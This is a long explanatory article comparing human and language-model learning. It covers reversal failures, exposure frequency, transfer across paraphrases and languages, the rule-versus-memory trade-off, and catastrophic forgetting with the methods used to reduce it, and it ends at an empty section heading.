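Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Ordinary next-token training left Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, near 0% on reversals. After they trained it to restore passages with some words blanked out, it reached 45% on the invented celebrities. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, reached 86%. When the researchers blanked out everything except the name, so that neither model ever had to predict it, both fell to 0%.

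Even when the models succeeded, they seem to have stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries rather than as one fact that works both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse and found the two far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

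Models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, but they can fail to reverse one learned in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled tests to separate word order from the meaning of inverse relations, and traced the failure to word order rather than meaning. Training on facts in both orders largely removed the failure.

People don't always recall things equally well in both directions either. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Han and McClelland cite decades of research on whether people recall learned pairs as well in one direction as in the other. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A forum comment, *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*,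 predicts that people would show the same pattern because they file such facts under the celebrity. This is a reasonable guess, though the comment offers no data. Questions about real celebrities are therefore weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than the chess experiment, in which people had learned the same statements as the models and could still reverse them.

### Do newer models still do this?

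They do, though the effect is smaller for well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for what comes second in the article (where did Oasis first play?), and a reverse question asks for what comes first (who first played at the Boardwalk?). The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point.

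Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions about facts they had stored. When GPT-5 answered immediately, it recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason first cut the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions and fail only to produce the answer. That may be right for these facts, but many of them probably also appear in the training text in the opposite order, so the models may have learned each direction separately.

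Invented facts avoid that problem. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on made-up celebrities. Ordinary fine-tuning failed completely on reversals, even with sixteen attempts at each question. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about what it had stored, which helped. Asked who was the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model went through the names it had learned, recalled each one's description, and rejected the architect, the hoverboard racer and the crime writer. Each check went from name to description, the direction it had learned. The method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers a description, and it did much worse than giving the same model the facts in its prompt. On some questions that required combining two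 stored facts, by contrast, reasoning did about as well as having the facts in the prompt.

The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and both now have successors. Longer reasoning in those successors probably hides more of the effect, but nothing in either study suggests that ordinary fine-tuning now stores a fact in both directions.

### How often a fact must appear

Fine-tuning can repeat eight statements 75 times, but during pretraining a fact appears only as often as people wrote it down. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same sentence. On multiple-choice questions, the models got 26 to 33% right for facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times and 79 to 89% for more frequent ones. The count is rough, since a sentence can mention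 Boeing and the 747 without saying that Boeing built the 747.

None of those models had more than 432 million parameters, and larger ones need fewer repetitions. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithms of model size and of how much the training text covered the topic. Those two factors explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families. Neither study gives a number of exposures after which a model knows a fact. There probably isn't one, because the chance of a right answer rises gradually.

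The spacing of the exposures matters too. Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented passages into a model's training text, also measured how fast the gains faded. If $R$ is the share of the gain that remains, then between $t_1$ and $t_2$ training steps after the last exposure it changes by

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Every doubling of the time since the last exposure therefore wipes out the same share of the original gain. Chang and colleagues extrapolate from the fading curves that a model will never learn a rare fact if the gaps between exposures are too long, however long training lasts. They did not observe this threshold directly. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one, but that a model late in pretraining gained no more than the same model early on.

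Young children can learn something from hearing a word or fact once. In a 1978 experiment, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a nursery teacher ask three- and four-year-olds to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The other tray was olive green, so the children could work out what the odd word meant. When tested later, many remembered part of the meaning, such as that "chromium" was a colour, though few knew exactly which colour. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom reported that children who had heard the made-up word "koba" for an unfamiliar object during a game could often still pick out the object a month later. They did about as well with a made-up fact about where an object came from, so the ability isn't limited to words.

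But children can pick out the right object without learning its name. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found in 2008 that two-year-olds could usually choose the unfamiliar object when they heard an unfamiliar word, but had mostly forgotten which word went with which object five minutes later. Their brief success is rather like a model's use of a word defined only in its prompt. The children remembered better when an adult held the object up and named it. Adults can need repetition too. People in the chess experiment needed ten rounds to learn eight short statements, presumably because the statements were arbitrary and easy to mix up. People's advantage in learning from one exposure is largest when the situation makes the meaning clear and they can connect the new fact to something they already know.

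### Storing a fact and being able to use it

A model can recite a sentence perfectly and still fail a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about some of those people. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models memorised the text but generally couldn't answer questions about the other people. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises the finding as showing that a model can recall a fact after such fine-tuning only if pretraining presented it in several wordings, and that more variety helps a lot.

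Suppose a biography always says that Anya was born on 2 October, grew up in Princeton and studied communications. When the model predicts "communications", it can use everything before it, including the birthday and the town. It doesn't have to link that subject to Anya's name in particular, so it may not recall the subject when a question contains only her name. If other versions of the biography reorder and reword the facts, her name is the only clue that is always there, so training strengthens the link between her name and each fact.

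Chang and colleagues saw part of this during pretraining. Ten identical copies of a passage raised the model's probability for the facts in it more than ten paraphrases did, but the gain from the copies faded faster, and the two gains ended up about equal.

A terse list of facts can even be poor training material for a model. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, invented events and wrote them up as news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. Models fine-tuned on these documents improved more at answering questions than models fine-tuned on structured lists of the same facts. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the models went through the shorter lists more often, which encourages memorizing the wording. Still, short lists were the worst material for fine-tuning here, whereas in the chess experiment a short ordered list was the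 best thing to put in a prompt or for a person to remember.

Translation is an extreme kind of paraphrase. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained small models on English and Arabic, adding invented facts such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles" a set number of times in each language. One exposure to a fact improved answers in the other language only 0.9% as much as it improved answers in the same language. At that rate, a model would need about 110 exposures in Arabic to improve an English answer as much as one exposure in English would. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17. A bilingual person who reads about the bicycles in Arabic can normally talk about them in English straight away.

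The surprisingly shallow cause was that the two languages did not share tokens. Gaber and colleagues made a second copy of English that differed only in the number assigned to each token. The grammar, ideas and spelling were the same, but facts learned in one copy did not carry over to the other at all, even in a larger model. When they used a dictionary to replace Arabic words with English ones, so that the two languages shared tokens, the 0.9% rose to as much as 12.6%. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, which may transfer more, but the experiment shows that a network can tie a fact closely to the tokens it was learned in.

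### Working it out early or looking it up later

The people in the chess experiment got round these problems in two ways, and researchers have tried versions of both on models. The first way, used by the rankers, was to do the thinking while learning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested a version of this by having a model draw conclusions from training text in its prompt, then adding those conclusions to the fine-tuning material. This improved results on several kinds of inference, but it requires someone to decide in advance which conclusions will be useful. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared on a second set of facts for which nobody had prepared conclusions.

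The non-rankers seem to have recalled the original statements when they needed them. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that this is a large part of what models lack. McClelland is an author of both this study and the chess experiment. The title comes from research on rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they later became hungry they ran straight to the food. They had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Models, by contrast, tend to learn what the current prediction requires. If a model has learned about two philosophers from a single sentence, "Plato taught Aristotle", Lampinen and colleagues expect this pattern:

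| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The researchers propose turning the hard case into the easy one by fetching the original text and putting it back into the prompt. They trained small models on thousands of invented relations but withheld the reverse of 200 of them. The ordinary model scored close to zero on those 200, while a model that was also given the relevant training document, mixed in with irrelevant ones, got most of them right. The researchers compare this retrieval to episodic memory, and point to evidence that damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas impairs some but not all latent learning in animals.

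The experiment made fetching easy because the researchers always included the right document among those supplied, whereas a real system has to find it. Models also needed practice at using what they fetched. When no training document stated a relation in both directions, they scored only about 12% on reversals, even with the right document in the prompt. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, fetching past episodes helped a simulated agent reach objects it had passed many times but never had to find. It still did much worse on these than on objects it had practised finding, perhaps because it had to turn a memory of passing an object into a whole route.

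## Memorising examples or finding the rule

In the chess experiment, people generalised better than fine-tuned models, but people don't always find a rule, and neural networks sometimes do. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave versions of one task to 530 people and to small transformers. They report in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* that whether learners find the rule depends largely on how varied the practice examples are. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. Its "attention" mechanism lets it draw on any earlier item in its input when it processes a later one.

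Each trial showed a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers. The answer was a digit from 0 to 9, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. During practice, the ring always contained a copy of the middle picture, and the right number was three steps clockwise from the copy. The researchers told people that a rule determined the answers, but didn't tell them the rule, and gave feedback after every answer. Each middle picture also had the same answer throughout practice. A person could work out the three-step rule, or ignore the ring and remember, for example, that the cat goes with 1.

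The researchers varied how often pictures repeated. They ranked the pictures and gave the one at rank $k$ a probability of

$$f(k) = \frac{1/k^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j} 1/j^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the Zipf exponent. When it was 0, all pictures were equally likely, and people saw 150 different pictures once each. With an exponent of 1, the most common picture appeared 25 times in 150 trials and the next most common 13 times. With 2, those counts were 92 and 23. With 4, people saw only three different pictures, which appeared 139, 9 and 2 times.

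Thirty people practised at each exponent, and by the end they averaged about 86% whatever the exponent. They then took three tests without feedback. One used new pictures, so only the rule could help. Another showed a practised picture in the middle but no copy in the ring, so only memory could help. The third showed a practised picture whose copy now pointed to a different number, so the rule and memory led to different answers.

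| Test | People, exponent 0 | People, exponent 4 | Transformers, exponent 0 | Transformers, exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures | 85.7% | 17.0% | about 100% | about 10% |
| Remembered pictures | 7.3% | 97.4% | about 10% | about 100% |

The scores for remembered pictures are less striking than they look because the test repeated pictures in the same proportions as practice. At exponent 4, more than nine questions in ten concerned a single picture that people had seen 139 times, whereas at exponent 0 they had to recall a number they had seen once. The scores for new pictures are more informative. They show that most people who had answered nearly everything correctly in practice hadn't found the rule, even though they knew one existed. This was presumably because pressing the same key kept working.

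People and transformers both switched from the rule to memory at an exponent of about 1, and on the conflict test they followed whichever they had learned. Hardly any learned both. Only 4% of people did well on both new and remembered pictures. About 7% of the transformers beat chance on both, but they still did poorly, and they beat chance partly by picking one of the seven numbers in the ring at random. A repeat with 120 new people gave the same pattern. The transformers needed 640,000 examples, while each person needed 150.

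Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield use the term "in-context learning" for using the ring and "in-weights learning" for recalling the pairs. These labels can mislead, because the ring contains the answer but not the three-step rule. Learners picked up the rule over many trials, and a transformer stores it in its weights. The trade-off is therefore between storing answers and storing a method for finding them.

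People and transformers also seem to find the answer in similar steps. In the transformer, one attention component linked each picture to the number three places on, and another matched the middle picture to its copy and read off the linked number. To see where people looked, the researchers blurred the screen for 40 new participants, who used the mouse to move a small clear window over it. On new pictures, those who had practised with varied examples visited the copy on 84.5% of trials and the right number on 82.8%. For those who had practised at exponent 2, the figures were 43.0% and 32.6%. But the transformer links all seven pictures to their numbers at once, while people link only the one they need.

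### Learning both at once

Since variety favours the rule and repetition favours memory, the researchers tried a mixture. Fifty people did 120 practice trials, half with equally likely pictures and half at exponent 2, in random order. They averaged 65.6% on new pictures and 57.4% on remembered ones. Those averages could come from two separate groups, one good at each test, so the researchers also scored each person on both abilities together:

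$$D = \frac{m_{\text{new}} - 0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{m_{\text{remembered}} - 0.1}{0.9}$$

The two $m$'s are a person's scores on the two tests, and 0.1 is the score for guessing. $D$ is 1 for someone perfect at both and 0 for someone at chance on either. It averaged 0.27 after mixed practice, compared with −0.02 at exponent 0 and 0.08 at exponent 2. Seventeen of the 50 people did well on both tests, as did about 31 of 50 transformers. Some of the trade-off may have remained after mixed practice. If the two abilities were unrelated, the group's averages would give a $D$ of about 0.33. The observed 0.27 is lower, so people who were good at one test were, if anything, slightly worse at the other.

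### Which lessons come first

People and transformers differed when the researchers stopped shuffling the mixture and taught one half before the other. Fifty people started with varied pictures and moved on to repetitive ones, and fifty did the reverse. Those who started with variety did better on new pictures and equally well on those that tested memory. By the researchers' estimate, their odds of a right answer on new pictures were about 14 times as high, though anything from 3 to 65 times would fit the data. Two further groups alternated between varied and repetitive blocks, and neither differed reliably from any other group, so it is unclear whether early variety helps or early repetition harms.

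Transformers did badly in either order. They learned whichever approach suited the first half, then lost it while learning the other. The researchers connect this with the limited success of early BabyLM entrants who tried to put training text in a helpful order. But people had only 60 trials in which to forget what they had learned first, and a transformer had far more. Holton, Braun and colleagues also found, in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, that learning a second, similar task made people worse at the first, much as it did networks.

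The order of examples in a prompt can help a transformer learn. Russin and colleagues built on a study in which people sorted items into two categories. When one feature decided the category, for example if all short lines were A and all long lines were B, people learned better from seeing all the A's followed by all the B's. When the category depended on two features together, they learned better from shuffled examples. A transformer that could learn only by changing its weights always did better with shuffled examples, because training on the B's overwrote what it had learned about the A's. The researchers then trained a transformer on 12,000 sorting tasks, after which it could learn a new one from examples in its prompt. For this transformer, grouping the examples helped when one feature decided the category. When the researchers also let it keep changing its weights, it reproduced both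 patterns seen in people.

However, the researchers had grouped the examples in all 12,000 tasks, and further tests confirmed that this was why grouping helped. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had no such preparation, but they also did better with grouped examples on the coloured-animal task. People did too. Only 36 of 60 worked out the unseen places with shuffled examples, compared with about four in five with grouped ones. Russin and colleagues suggest that the two LLMs picked up the preference from ordinary writing, which tends to keep related things together.

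### Is in-context learning like working memory?

Russin and colleagues base their comparison of in-context learning with working memory partly on how each affects lasting storage. As in the Canberra example, a training update is weaker the closer the model already is to the right answer. If the prompt raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.99, the update is one-fortieth as strong. Training on a task that the model can already do from its prompt therefore changes its weights very little.

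To test this, the researchers randomly blocked a transformer's attention to some of the examples in its prompt. The model learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but it remembered more once the examples were gone. People also learn more slowly but retain more when they have to keep track of more items at once. When working memory can handle the task, brain recordings show weaker signals of surprise at the outcome. Michael Frank, one of the researchers, explains in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) that errors cue the brain to update long-term memory. Ellie Pavlick, another researcher, adds that people learn their hundredth board game much faster than their first, just as the transformer could learn from a prompt only after thousands of earlier tasks.

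The likeness is weaker in capacity, because a transformer can access the whole prompt, while a person has to keep the information active in memory. Transformers still have limits in practice. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested open models of up to 12 billion parameters by giving them a list of pairs, some filler text, and a question about one pair. Depending on the model, recall fell halfway to chance at between 3 and 24 pairs, and 24 was the most the test could register. The median was 3 pairs for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. The low figures look rather like human limits, but a limit that varies this much with the training method is probably not the same kind as a person's.

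Outdated information also affects people and models differently. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gave models a stream of text that repeatedly updated the values of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values. Telling the models to disregard the earlier values barely helped. Larger models were more resistant to this interference, but models that could accept longer prompts were not. Outdated values also impair people's recall, but in earlier experiments the decline levelled off, apparently because people can discard an old value before taking in a new one.

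However, those experiments used much smaller tasks. With 46 categories and 400 updates per category, a model had to read 18,400 entries, and no person could keep 46 running values in mind. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The comparison with working memory seems soundest for the effect on long-term learning, and weakest for how much people and models can hold and how they deal with outdated information.

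### From two layers to large models

The transformers in the picture task had two layers, each with one attention component. Versions with up to ten layers showed the same trade-off, as did two-layer transformers on a task that, like the chess one, required chaining comparisons. All of these are far smaller than an LLM, and Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn that size and pretraining may change the results.

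Large models can do both. The same model can name the capital of Australia from its weights and apply an unfamiliar rule from its prompt. This fits the result for mixed practice, since a large collection of text contains both facts repeated many times and passages that appear only once. But nobody has shown that this mixture is why large models can do both, and the either-or result from the small transformers shouldn't be applied to LLMs.

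A milder version of the trade-off does appear in language models. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer exam questions, with eight documents in each prompt. When these documents came from the subject of the question, the models later did better with helpful documents but worse with none, and misleading documents were more likely to lead them to wrong answers. The researchers also pretrained smaller models on the same amount of text from books, varying how much preceding text the models could use at once. Accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked at about 2,000 tokens, then declined as the limit increased.

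LLMs' results on conflict tests are less orderly than those from the picture task. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 models falsehoods such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models answered from memory more often, partly because smaller ones didn't know some of the facts. Seventeen of the models also answered from memory more often for countries that people write about more, which resembles the effect of repetition in the picture task. The largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

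In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models dozens of reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise counted as "negative", and asked them to label another review. Larger models followed the swapped labels more often, while on one set of film reviews small models kept to the usual meaning. This is compatible with the apparently opposite effect of size described earlier, because dozens of consistent examples establish a rule, whereas a single false sentence about Poland could easily be a mistake.

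Wen and colleagues also found that the preference can flip during training. In another test, the prompt contained sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. A version of OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, saved after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, got 81% of these final sums right. After 2.19 trillion tokens it got none right, because it continued the sequence instead of doing the sum. After 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed steady throughout. In a small follow-up, the researchers continued the training on text chosen because it had earlier favoured either doing the sum or continuing the sequence, and the model settled into whichever habit the text had favoured.

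## When new learning erases old

The transformers in the picture task lost the approach they had learned first once their training moved on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the same problem in 1989, in a small network that was learning to add. They taught it the 17 sums that include a 1, such as 3 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they taught it only the 17 sums that include a 2. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that the network still got 57% of the old sums right after one pass through the new ones, and 30% after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) adds that accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning *catastrophic interference*, or catastrophic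 forgetting.

People forget in this situation too, but much less. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". Once they knew all eight, they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McLaren (1993) reports in *APECS* that by the time people got more than 90% of the second list right, their recall of the first had fallen to about 50%. Results from control groups suggested that time alone did not explain the drop. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task, even a little training on the second list wiped out nearly all of the first.

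Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment, then retrained the network on the old sums mixed with equally hard new ones that included a 3. Over 25 passes it made fewer mistakes on the old sums than on the new ones, so its weights must have kept some trace of the old sums. The researchers blamed much of the forgetting on a rigid training schedule, since children who move on to harder sums still meet the easy ones. French notes that later work found cases in which the loss was more severe.

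### A network with two weights

A very small network is enough to show the cause. Suppose it predicts whether an animal can fly, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, by adding up one weight for each feature the animal has. The weight $b$ is for being a bird and $s$ is for singing. A robin has both features, so its output is $b + s$. A penguin is a bird that doesn't sing, so its output is just $b$. In each lesson, the training program changes the weight of every feature the animal has:

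$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\text{target} - \text{output})$$

Let the learning rate $\eta$ be 0.5 and both weights start at zero. One lesson on the robin raises each weight to 0.5, so the network outputs exactly 1 for the robin. It also outputs 0.5 for the penguin, which is wrong but reasonable for a network trained on only one bird. Now the lessons switch to the penguin alone.

| Penguin lessons | $b$ | $s$ | Penguin (target −1) | Robin (target +1) |
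|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.625 | 0.5 | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.5 | −0.81 | −0.31 |

After two lessons, the network predicts that robins can't fly. Correcting the error on penguins lowered $b$, which the prediction for robins also depends on. The lessons no longer included robins, so the growing error on robins had no effect on the updates. A rise in $s$ could have made up for the fall in $b$, but $s$ didn't change because penguins don't sing.

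The network can get both animals right with $b = -1$ and $s = 2$, and lessons that alternate between the animals gradually bring it to these values. Similarly, McLaren describes how a network that alternated between the two word lists could learn both perfectly.

In this network, the damage from one lesson is easy to calculate:

$$\text{change in old answer} = \eta \times \text{error on new example} \times \text{overlap}$$

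The overlap is the number of features the two animals share, which is one here. The first penguin lesson changes the robin's output by 0.5 × (−1.5) × 1 = −0.75, as in the table. In a network with many layers, the relation holds only roughly and only for small steps, but it still shows the main ways to limit forgetting. A trainer can take smaller steps, reduce the overlap, or keep the old examples in the lessons so that errors on them also affect the weights. Reducing the overlap has a drawback, because the network could learn something about penguins from the robin only through the weight they shared. French reports that early methods of this kind reduced forgetting but made networks worse at generalising.

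### Fast and slow learning in the brain

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, suggested that these failures might explain why the brain has both a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning neocortex. A network can find what many experiences have in common if it learns each one gradually, mixed in with the others. But an animal can't wait for hundreds of repetitions to remember where it met a predator. On their account, each replay of a stored event changes the neocortex's connections only a little. McClelland and Goddard (1996), in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe these replays as mixed in with ongoing experience, which would give the neocortex something like the alternating lessons that preserve what a network has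 learned about the robin.

Much of the original evidence came from patients with brain damage. In 1953 a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of Henry Molaison, known in the literature as HM, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, and he had lost those of the preceding weeks and months. His older memories seemed intact. In some other patients, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Patients with this damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a shape they see only in a mirror, which suggests that gradual learning can happen without the hippocampus.

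McClelland and colleagues cite animal experiments as evidence that memories move out of the hippocampus over time, rather than recent memories simply being more fragile. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed as if it had never happened, while rats that lost it after a longer wait did much better. If the memory had only been fading, the rats with the longer wait should have done worse.

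Experiments have supported the theory's account of replay. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while it explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay in sleeping rats, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. Engineers have also found replay useful. Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence* describes game-playing networks that store recent episodes of play and train on them in mixed order, so that one run of similar experiences doesn't dominate the training.

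The claim that the neocortex always learns slowly has held up less well. Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats for weeks on where to find food of different flavours in one arena. In 2007 they reported that the trained rats could learn two new flavours and their places in a single trial, and that the memories survived even when the hippocampus was damaged just two days later. McClelland later showed that the theory's own networks also learn quickly when new information fits what they have already learned. The theory now holds that the neocortex is slow mainly with information that conflicts with its existing knowledge, as in the penguin example. The revision is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to specify in advance what counts as fitting existing knowledge.

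### Interference and change in human memory

Having two memory systems doesn't make people immune to interference, and old learning can also interfere with new. In 1957, Underwood compared studies of word lists and found that people who had learned no earlier lists forgot about a quarter of a list in a day, while those who had learned many forgot about three quarters. Volunteers in such experiments had often taken part in earlier ones, so psychologists had been overestimating how fast people normally forget.

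Human movement skills can be lost in a way closer to the network's collapse. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reported catastrophic forgetting under some conditions and apparent immunity to it under others. In a related 1996 experiment, people moved a handle while a robot arm pushed it off course. Learning to resist an opposite push straight afterwards disrupted the first skill, whereas a four-hour gap seemed to protect it. In 2004, however, three laboratories reported full interference in such tasks even after a week. Time to consolidate a skill therefore may not protect it when the next skill requires opposite movements in the same situation.

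Recalling a memory can also open it to change. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone, played it again a day later, and then gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The rats lost much of their fear. The drug had no such effect on rats that hadn't heard the tone again, so recall seems to have made a settled memory unstable. In 2007 Almut Hupbach and colleagues had people learn one set of objects and then a second set two days later. Participants who were reminded of the first session before learning the second set later mixed many more of the new objects into their recall of the first. Psychologists disagree about whether the reminder changed the original memory or only linked both sets to the same occasion.

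A language model has no equivalent, because ordinary use leaves its weights alone. Its knowledge is at risk only when someone trains it again.

### How much language models forget

Teaching a model new facts can erase much of its earlier knowledge. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught 1,000 trivia facts to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using only many paraphrases of a single fact for each update. Afterwards, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge, had fallen by 89%.

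Commercial developers don't train this way, and their models lose less. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after further training in nearly 30 cases. They checked each question separately, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others has the same average score, but someone who needed one of the forgotten answers is worse off. They counted the answers that went from right to wrong and subtracted the number they would expect from lucky guesses.

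Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was higher for questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models generally forgot less. Training models to follow instructions or to reason also often brought large gains in mathematics. Variety probably explains much of the difference from Lin and colleagues' result, since developers train on broad mixtures of data rather than a thousand isolated facts.

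Some of the apparent forgetting may also be a failure to retrieve what the model still stores. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue into computer code, with the answer somewhere in the output. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Similarly, Hetherington and Seidenberg's network could quickly relearn the old sums. A wrong answer shows that a learner can't produce the fact at that moment, but the fact may still be stored.

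Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to a language model's last layer, which holds a set of weights for each token that help determine its score. They froze different parts of models during training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the last-layer weights for tokens that rarely occurred in the new text. In the Canberra example, each update raised the score of the right token and lowered the scores of the others. If a token never appears in the new text, updates lower its score and nothing raises it again, which may be why forgetting is concentrated in these weights. A one-line change to the training program removed between 39 and 68% of the forgetting in the seven of eight settings where training was stable. Trying to repair the same weights after training recovered less than 5%.

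### Protecting what a model knows

The oldest remedy is to mix old material in with the new, as in the alternating lessons. Developers often can't do this with someone else's model, because they don't have its training text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models generate their own practice examples instead. They first tested this on a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When it also practised on examples that a saved copy of itself had generated before each new task, it forgot nothing.

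The method also worked on a version of Llama with a billion parameters. The researchers gave the model nothing but the marker that opens a text and let it continue. Out came the start of a report on a clinical trial, a history of the Cinderella story and a piece of Python code. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalising changes to its predictions on such text:

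$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old material counts. Replaying the self-written text with this penalty nearly eliminated forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge, but the type of penalty mattered. When the researchers replaced the self-written text with another model's training data and trained Llama to predict it in the ordinary way, forgetting was worse than with no replay at all. They suggest that the model was then learning a second new kind of text. Replay also can't help much when a model has no spare capacity, because the model must then lose something old to learn something new.

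Marek and colleagues' replay resembles replay during sleep in that the learner rehearses material it produces itself. But their replay protects old knowledge while the model learns from new text, whereas the hippocampus is thought to replay new events so that the neocortex can learn them.

Another common approach is to add small modules to the model. The best known, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set alongside them. Old answers can still change, because the model adds the module's output to its own. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, LoRA reduced the drop on NaturalQuestions only from 89% to 71%. In one of Marek and colleagues' comparisons, it learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. Other work has found that it learns less but forgets less, so its effect seems to depend on the task and settings.

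Lin and colleagues' own method reduces the overlap. They replaced part of one layer with a million memory slots, only a few of which the model uses for each token. Some slots help with grammar and other general tasks, so changing them could harm the model's performance on much else. To avoid this, the training program ranks slots by how heavily the model uses them for the new fact compared with ordinary text, and changes only the top 500. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other methods, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%. When the researchers updated every slot the model used, much of the forgetting returned.

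This is fairly close to the division of labour in McClelland and colleagues' theory, which has little overlap where facts are learned quickly and plenty elsewhere. However, the model needed the slots from the start. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) have since added them to an existing Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and report minimal forgetting. Nobody has yet shown that the method works over years of updates to a large commercial model. Lin and colleagues argue that replay is also difficult in that setting, because the amount to rehearse keeps growing and each round of post-training adds more to preserve.

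### Models that keep learning after release

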